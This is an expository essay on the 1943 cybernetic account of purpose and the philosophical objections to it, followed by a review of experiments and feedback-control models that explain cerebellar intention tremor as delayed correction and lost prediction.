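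The two definitions of negative feedback also give different answers when the Moth hunts, which is the case that matters most here. Its late corrections strengthen the swing, so the feedback is no longer negative if "negative" means opposing the current movement. It is still negative, but works badly, if the term means control by the remaining error. The 1943 paper used both ideas, since it defined negative feedback by the error but also called badly damped feedback positive at some frequencies. Its tremor example works only if the definition by error takes priority. Otherwise, a strict reader could conclude that the patient's reach stops being "teleological", in the paper's sense, just when the tremor begins.

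The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's criticism, a reply and his rejoinder. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) used their example of a car following a man to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls steered it instead of a driver. This is a good defence of studying people and machines by the same methods, because an observer could work out the target from the car's corrections in either case, even if the car kept swerving past the man. It does not settle whether the automatic car has a purpose in the sense that the driver has one.

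They also rebuked Taylor for not saying what he meant by purpose. In his rejoinder he accepted the rebuke as fair but still thought fundamental questions remained. One of his objections was that people can pursue things that do not exist or are not where they look for them. A man feeling in his pocket for matches has a purpose even if the pocket is empty, but no signal from the matches can guide his hand. By contrast, Wiener described the cart in the dark as a machine that had not been given a purpose. One could reply that the man's brain holds a description of the matches and compares what he feels with it. The goal would then be inside the man, and the 1943 phrase "signals from the goal" would need revising.

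The philosopher Hans Jonas raised a different objection in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), based on the distinction between serving a purpose and having one. In his view, a self-steering machine serves its makers' purposes, while an animal acts for its own sake because it has needs and must keep itself alive. He argued that feedback can explain how both of them steer but does not explain why anything matters to the animal.

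On this view, the patient and the cart fail in different senses, because only the patient wanted something, the water, and lost it. When the Moth swung past the lamp, it did what its builders wanted, since they had turned up the gain to demonstrate a tremor. The objection does not refute the physiological claim, because an unstable feedback loop could still make the patient spill the water even if no machine has a purpose of its own.

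## What studies of cerebellar tremor have found

Experiments on monkeys and patients suggest that cerebellar damage mainly delays corrections. There is much less evidence that it makes them too strong. The leading explanation is that the brain can no longer predict where the limb is and has to wait for sensory feedback.

### How patients miss

In lectures in 1922, the British neurologist Gordon Holmes described the movements of patients with cerebellar damage. *Pathophysiology of Cerebellar Tremor* (Kakei, Manto and colleagues, 2021) quotes his description at length. When a patient tried to touch a series of points, the finger might shoot past the mark, come back too far and sway until it touched. It might also stop short and advance in irregular jerks. In some patients, the swaying continued even after the finger had reached the nose.

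The overshoot and the widening swing both resemble the case of the glass of water. The Movement Disorder Society defines intention tremor as tremor that grows as the limb nears a visual target, and says its frequency is mainly below 5 Hz (swings per second).

A feedback loop whose only fault is too much gain carries the hand past the target, so it does not explain why some of Holmes's patients stopped short. It also does not explain why his patients often moved irregularly, because such a loop swings at a regular pace. Holmes thought that uneven muscle contractions caused part of the tremor, and that patients added to it when they tried to correct errors of range and direction.

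### A braking command that comes too late

In *Effects of Changes in Mechanical State of Limb on Cerebellar Intention Tremor*, Vilis and Hore (1977) produced the tremor in monkeys. They implanted probes beside the cerebellar nuclei, the groups of cells through which the cerebellum sends out its signals, and cooled the probes to 10°C to disrupt the nuclei temporarily. Each of the three monkeys moved a handle by bending or straightening its elbow, and held the handle still against sudden pushes from a motor.

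At normal temperature the arm made at most a few small swings, at 5 to 7 Hz. During cooling, two of the three monkeys consistently made larger swings at 3 to 5 Hz, and in one of them the tremor often continued for many seconds. The third monkey had little or no tremor. An arm resting at the monkey's side did not shake.

Vilis and Hore then changed the load on the arm. Extra mass slowed the tremor and a spring made it faster, while friction made the swings smaller but hardly changed their frequency. A rhythm generated entirely within the brain should have stayed at the same frequency under every load. Mass and springs would also change the frequency of a purely mechanical vibration, but that would have died away, and these swings sometimes lasted many seconds. The arm muscles also fired in alternating bursts that drove each swing.

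Vilis and Hore suggested that some added lag caused the tremor, which did not seem to come from excessive gain. They measured how strongly a muscle responded in the first 100 milliseconds after a push stretched it, and found no relation between changes in this response and the severity of the tremor. In the monkey that shook most, cooling barely altered the response. Making the muscles work against a larger steady load, which raises the gain of reflexes, made the tremor faster, whereas cooling had made it slower.

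Vilis and Hore looked for that lag in a second set of experiments, again with three monkeys, reported in *Central Neural Mechanisms Contributing to Cerebellar Tremor Produced by Limb Perturbations* (1980). They rewarded the monkeys for returning the handle to its target within 200 milliseconds of a push. As the probes grew colder, the swings became larger and more numerous, and their frequency fell gradually from 6–8 Hz to 3–5 Hz.

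To return the arm accurately, one muscle has to pull it back and the opposite muscle has to brake it. The braking muscle normally became active 70 to 100 milliseconds after the push, about when the returning arm began to stretch it. Cooling left the pull largely unchanged but delayed the braking, so the arm went past the target. The braking muscle then stayed active too long and drove the arm back the other way. The first muscle also braked this new movement late, and the tremor continued.

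Vilis and Hore traced the delay to the motor cortex, the part of the brain's surface that sends commands to the muscles. They analysed 74 cells there that responded to the pushes, 24 of which closely followed the activity of the biceps or triceps. These 24 cells first responded 20 to 50 milliseconds after the push, and cooling did not change this response in 15 of them. A second response normally came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the push. When this response was related to the braking muscle, it often began before the returning arm had stretched that muscle, so the stretch could not have caused it. During cooling, the second response was delayed in 17 of the 24 cells and came after the stretch had begun.

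Vilis and Hore concluded that the cerebellum normally sends the motor cortex an advance signal for when to brake. Without this signal, the cortex can respond only after it receives signals from the stretched muscle. This is strong evidence because it identifies a particular command that comes late and shows how the delay prolongs the swing. But the experiment involved only the elbow, and the monkeys knew the size and direction of the pushes in advance. The tremor also became marked only after some weeks of experiments, perhaps because repeated cooling had permanently damaged the nuclei.

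### Resetting the rhythm with a push

Briefly pushing a trembling arm can help show whether the tremor depends on signals from the arm. If the tremor comes from a loop that runs through the arm, the push should shift the timing of later swings by changing the arm's position. If cells in the brain generate the rhythm independently of the arm, the swings should soon return to their original timing.

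Vilis and Hore pushed the cooled monkeys' arms at random moments during the tremor. They then lined up 20 recordings by the time of the push and averaged them. The swings before the push cancelled out because their timing was random, but a clear rhythm appeared after it, so the push had brought the swings in the different recordings into step. They did not match perfectly, and in one recording the arm ended up half a cycle out of step with the average.

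Researchers express the degree of resetting as a number from 0, when the old rhythm continues, to 1, when the push alone determines the new timing. *Tremor and Clonus* gives values near 0.5 for a monkey with cooled nuclei, near 0 for a patient with Parkinson's disease, and near 1 for a patient with essential tremor, a common shaking of the hands during movement or while holding a posture.

Vilis and Hore attributed the incomplete resetting to their small pushes. In a linear model of a reflex loop, a stronger push produces more resetting, so the middle value does not mean that half of the monkey's tremor came from the brain. A value near 1 does not prove that there is a reflex loop either. Kakei and colleagues attribute essential tremor to a rhythm that begins in the brainstem, and a push could reset such a rhythm if the cells that generate it receive signals from the limb. The monkey results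 show that signals from the limb influence the tremor, and the changes produced by different loads make a loop the likelier source.

Experiments that cut the sensory nerves from the arm have given conflicting results, although this would seem to be a more decisive test. According to Vilis and Hore, the neurologist Derek Denny-Brown reported that cutting the nerves abolished the tremor, whereas Liu and Chambers still saw a tremor when they made monkeys with these nerves cut reach for a goal. Vilis and Hore first doubted that this was the same tremor. In 1980 they suggested instead that the nervous system contains several loops, any of which can become unstable after the right injury.

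### Limb sense and sight

In *A Kinematic And Electromyographic Study Of The Mechanisms Contributing To Cerebellar Intention Tremor*, Flament (1987) used the same cooling method in six monkeys to test which senses the tremor depends on, a question the 1943 paper left open. The tremor after a voluntary movement behaved like the tremor after a push, and neither depended on seeing the limb. Signals from stretched muscles were essential for the typical tremor of 3 to 4 Hz. This supports Wiener's 1948 account, which added proprioception.

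Flament also found shaking during the movement. The braking muscle fired too early and knocked the arm off course, and the other muscle corrected it 50 to 80 milliseconds later. The correction was proportional to the deflection, as in the simple feedback loops that engineers analyse. The early burst was no longer accurately programmed and seemed to come from the stretching of the braking muscle, so a reflex may have started the shaking as well as kept it going.

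Sight seems to matter more in people. In *Visual and mechanical control of postural and kinetic tremor in cerebellar system disorders*, Sanes, LeWitt and Mauritz found that tremor in five patients was greatest when the patients used visual cues to guide their movements. Kakei and colleagues likewise report that intention tremor grows when a patient follows a visible target and shrinks when the patient moves to a remembered one.

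The two sets of results are compatible if patients use more than one loop. By the formula for a smoothly moving hand, a loop with a visual delay of 150 milliseconds oscillates at about 1.7 Hz at its stability limit, and the weight of the arm would slow it further. A tremor of 3 to 4 Hz therefore needs a faster loop, such as one through the muscles' stretch receptors. Visual corrections could add slower swings or make the patient correct more often.

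### Predicting the arm

Sensory signals take between 50 and 400 milliseconds to influence a movement, depending on the sense and the task, according to *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria*. A quick reach may last only a few hundred milliseconds, so corrections based on the senses alone often respond to a position the hand has already left. Many researchers think the brain compensates for this delay with a forward model, a mechanism that predicts the body's current or future state from the commands already sent. The cerebellum is a plausible site for this mechanism because it receives copies of motor commands as well as signals from the limbs.

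The equation for the smoothly moving hand shows what a prediction can do:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

Suppose the delay τ is 0.1 seconds and k is 20 per second. Then kτ is 2, above the stability limit of 1.57. A hand that starts 10 cm from a glass overshoots it by 15 cm, then oscillates at about 2.7 Hz, with the swings nearly doubling in size each cycle.

Now suppose the brain takes the old distance and subtracts the movement its commands have produced since then. If it does this correctly, the result is the present distance, and the equation becomes dx/dt = −k·x(t). The distance shrinks as e^(−20t), so the hand is 1.4 cm from the glass after 0.1 seconds and less than 2 mm from it after 0.2 seconds. The hand never overshoots, even though the senses are as slow as before and the gain is the same.

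A forward model can also be partly wrong. Let p be the fraction of the recent movement that the brain takes into account, so that its estimate of the distance is p·x(t) + (1 − p)·x(t − τ). With the same gain and delay, different values of p produce very different reaches.

| p | What the brain assumes | What the hand does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | it has not moved since the last report | goes 15 cm past, then swings ever more widely |
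| 0.5 | it has moved half as far as it really has | goes 3.8 cm past, then settles |
| 1 | it has moved as far as it really has | reaches the glass without overshooting |
| 1.5 | it has moved half as far again as it really has | almost stops 3.7 cm short, then speeds up again |

The last case resembles the movements of Holmes's patients who stopped short and advanced in jerks. Excessive gain alone could not explain those movements. If the prediction errors varied from moment to moment, the movement would also be irregular.

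There is some direct evidence that prediction is lost. Kakei and colleagues describe an experiment in which people followed a moving target with the wrist. In 13 healthy people, the slow, predictive part of the movement lagged the target by 66 milliseconds, too short a delay for them to have been waiting for visual feedback. In 19 patients, the lag was 172 milliseconds. The same group recorded from cells in the cerebellum and found that its output contained information about the signals it would receive up to 200 milliseconds later.

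Cabaraux, Gandini and colleagues (2020) argued for this account in *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions*, but acknowledged that researchers still did not agree on why patients overshoot and undershoot.

### Measuring the loop in patients

Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged to improve reaching*, investigated which part of the loop differs in patients. Eleven patients and eleven healthy people of similar age sat with one arm in a robotic frame that let only the elbow move. A screen hid the arm and showed the fingertip's position as a dot, and participants had to keep the dot on a moving target. The target's path combined 15 frequencies, from 0.1 to 2.35 Hz, to make it hard to predict.

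In some trials the dot moved 35 per cent further than the finger, and in others 35 per cent less. People who used the sight of the dot to control the arm would make smaller movements in the first case and larger ones in the second. Both groups did this, so the patients could evidently use visual feedback. Neither group compensated fully, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

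Zimmet and colleagues then fitted many versions of a feedback loop to the movements. In each of the four best versions, the same k, between 2.5 and 2.8 per second, fit both groups. The fitted delay in sensing one's own movement was zero for the healthy people and between 141 and 183 milliseconds for the patients. Nerves always take time to carry signals, so the zero suggests that healthy people were using a prediction. Engineers call a controller that works this way a Smith predictor. It simulates the machine under control, uses the simulation to make corrections, and later compares the simulation with the delayed measurements.

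When the target followed a single, predictable rhythm, the healthy people tracked it with almost no lag, while the patients fell further behind as the rhythm became faster. The patients may therefore have had trouble predicting the target's movement as well as the arm's.

The fitted values do not explain the tremor itself. For the patients, k times the delay is between 0.38 and 0.48, or at most 0.6 with the display's own delay of 46 milliseconds included. A loop begins to overshoot when this product reaches 0.37, but its swings grow only above 1.57. The loop that Zimmet and colleagues measured would therefore overshoot a little and settle quickly. It explains why patients lag behind a moving target, but a growing tremor must involve a faster loop, a higher gain during reaching, or errors that the model leaves out.

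In another experiment, twelve patients bent the elbow by 30 degrees to reach a target. The computer shifted the dot in proportion to the arm's acceleration. For patients who tended to overshoot, it displayed the dot behind the finger while the arm sped up and ahead of it while the arm slowed down, so the dot seemed to arrive early and the patients stopped sooner. For those who tended to stop short, it shifted the dot the opposite way. When the shift was adjusted for each patient, the arm's first stopping point was closer to the target.

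Zimmet and colleagues gave two explanations for the shift. The one that better fits the patients who overshot is that each patient's forward model has the wrong value for the arm's inertia, and the shift offsets the error. The other is that the shift makes up for delay, but by their own description, the setting that helped these patients made the visual signal later. Even with the shift, the arm still oscillated around the target after the first correction.

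A newer study, *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, revises the finding that the gain is the same. It separates responses to unexpected visual disturbances from planned movements. The patients' feedback delay was 144 milliseconds, compared with 123 in the comparison group, and their gain was significantly smaller. The authors suspect that the smaller gain is a useful adjustment to the delay rather than a result of the damage. Zimmet and colleagues also cite an experiment in which sudden pushes on the arm produced weaker and slightly later reflex responses in patients. None of these results suggests that cerebellar damage increases the gain.

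### A rhythm from the inferior olive

Feedback through the limb may not cause every cerebellar tremor. Kakei and colleagues propose that irregular tremors come from a faulty forward model, and regular ones from the inferior olive, a group of cells in the brainstem that sends signals to the cerebellum.

Direct electrical connections between cells in the olive can make them fire together. The cerebellum sends the olive inhibitory signals that weaken these connections. If an injury removes the inhibition, the cells may begin to fire in unison, and their rhythm then passes through the cerebellar nuclei and the motor cortex to the muscles. The drug harmaline also makes the olive's cells fire together, and mice begin to shake within five minutes of an injection. A tremor can start this way without any error in the position of the hand.

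Kakei and colleagues use this mechanism to explain essential tremor and some tremors that appear weeks or months after a stroke. They place intention tremor in the forward-model group. Because the pathways for the two mechanisms run close together, one injury may cause both kinds of tremor. Kakei and colleagues also suggest that an abnormal rhythm from the olive could gradually impair the forward model.

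But regularity is a doubtful way to tell the two apart. Vilis and Hore's monkeys shook regularly while they moved the handle, but the same cooling made their arms swing irregularly when they reached freely for a piece of apple. The handle largely confined the movement to the elbow, whereas a free reach involves several joints whose movements disturb one another. The regular tremor is also unlikely to have come from the olive, because the olive's rhythm would have had to pass through the nuclei that the cooling disrupted.

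### The 1943 claim in the light of this evidence

Rosenblueth and colleagues discussed prediction in the paragraph after their claim about the cerebellum, but did not connect it with the cerebellum or the patient. In their example, a cat chasing a mouse has to predict only the mouse's path, while someone who throws a stone at a moving target must also predict the path of the stone. The second case is closer to a forward model, since the thrower predicts the result of their own action, but they did not discuss predicting the position of the arm.

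Wiener came closer in 1948 with what he called anticipatory feedback, in which a system corrects for an expected error. But the duck hunter in his example also predicts where the target will be. A patient lifting a glass to the mouth needs to know where the hand is now, but has little need to predict the target, because the mouth hardly moves.

Wiener's diagnosis of excessive feedback and the modern diagnosis of lost prediction can describe the same unstable loop. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, an accurate forward model makes a k of 20 harmless, though the same gain would be excessive without a forward model. In the equation with p, the swings grow at that gain only if the brain takes account of less than about 13 per cent of the recent movement. The threshold rises to about 36 per cent at a k of 40. Either a lower gain or better prediction could therefore make a patient steadier.

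The two accounts differ, however, on what the injury changes. If it raised the gain, the reflexes should be stronger and the tremor no slower. But the monkeys' reflexes were unrelated to their tremor, the tremor slowed as the cooling deepened, and the patients' measured gain was normal or low. The evidence favours a loss of prediction, which leaves a normal gain too high for the remaining delay.

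The 1943 diagnosis of inadequate damping fits the evidence better than Wiener's later one. Vilis and Hore suggested that the cerebellum might use the forearm's velocity to predict its future position. A correction that includes velocity starts to brake the arm before it reaches the target, which is also how an engineer would damp an oscillating machine.
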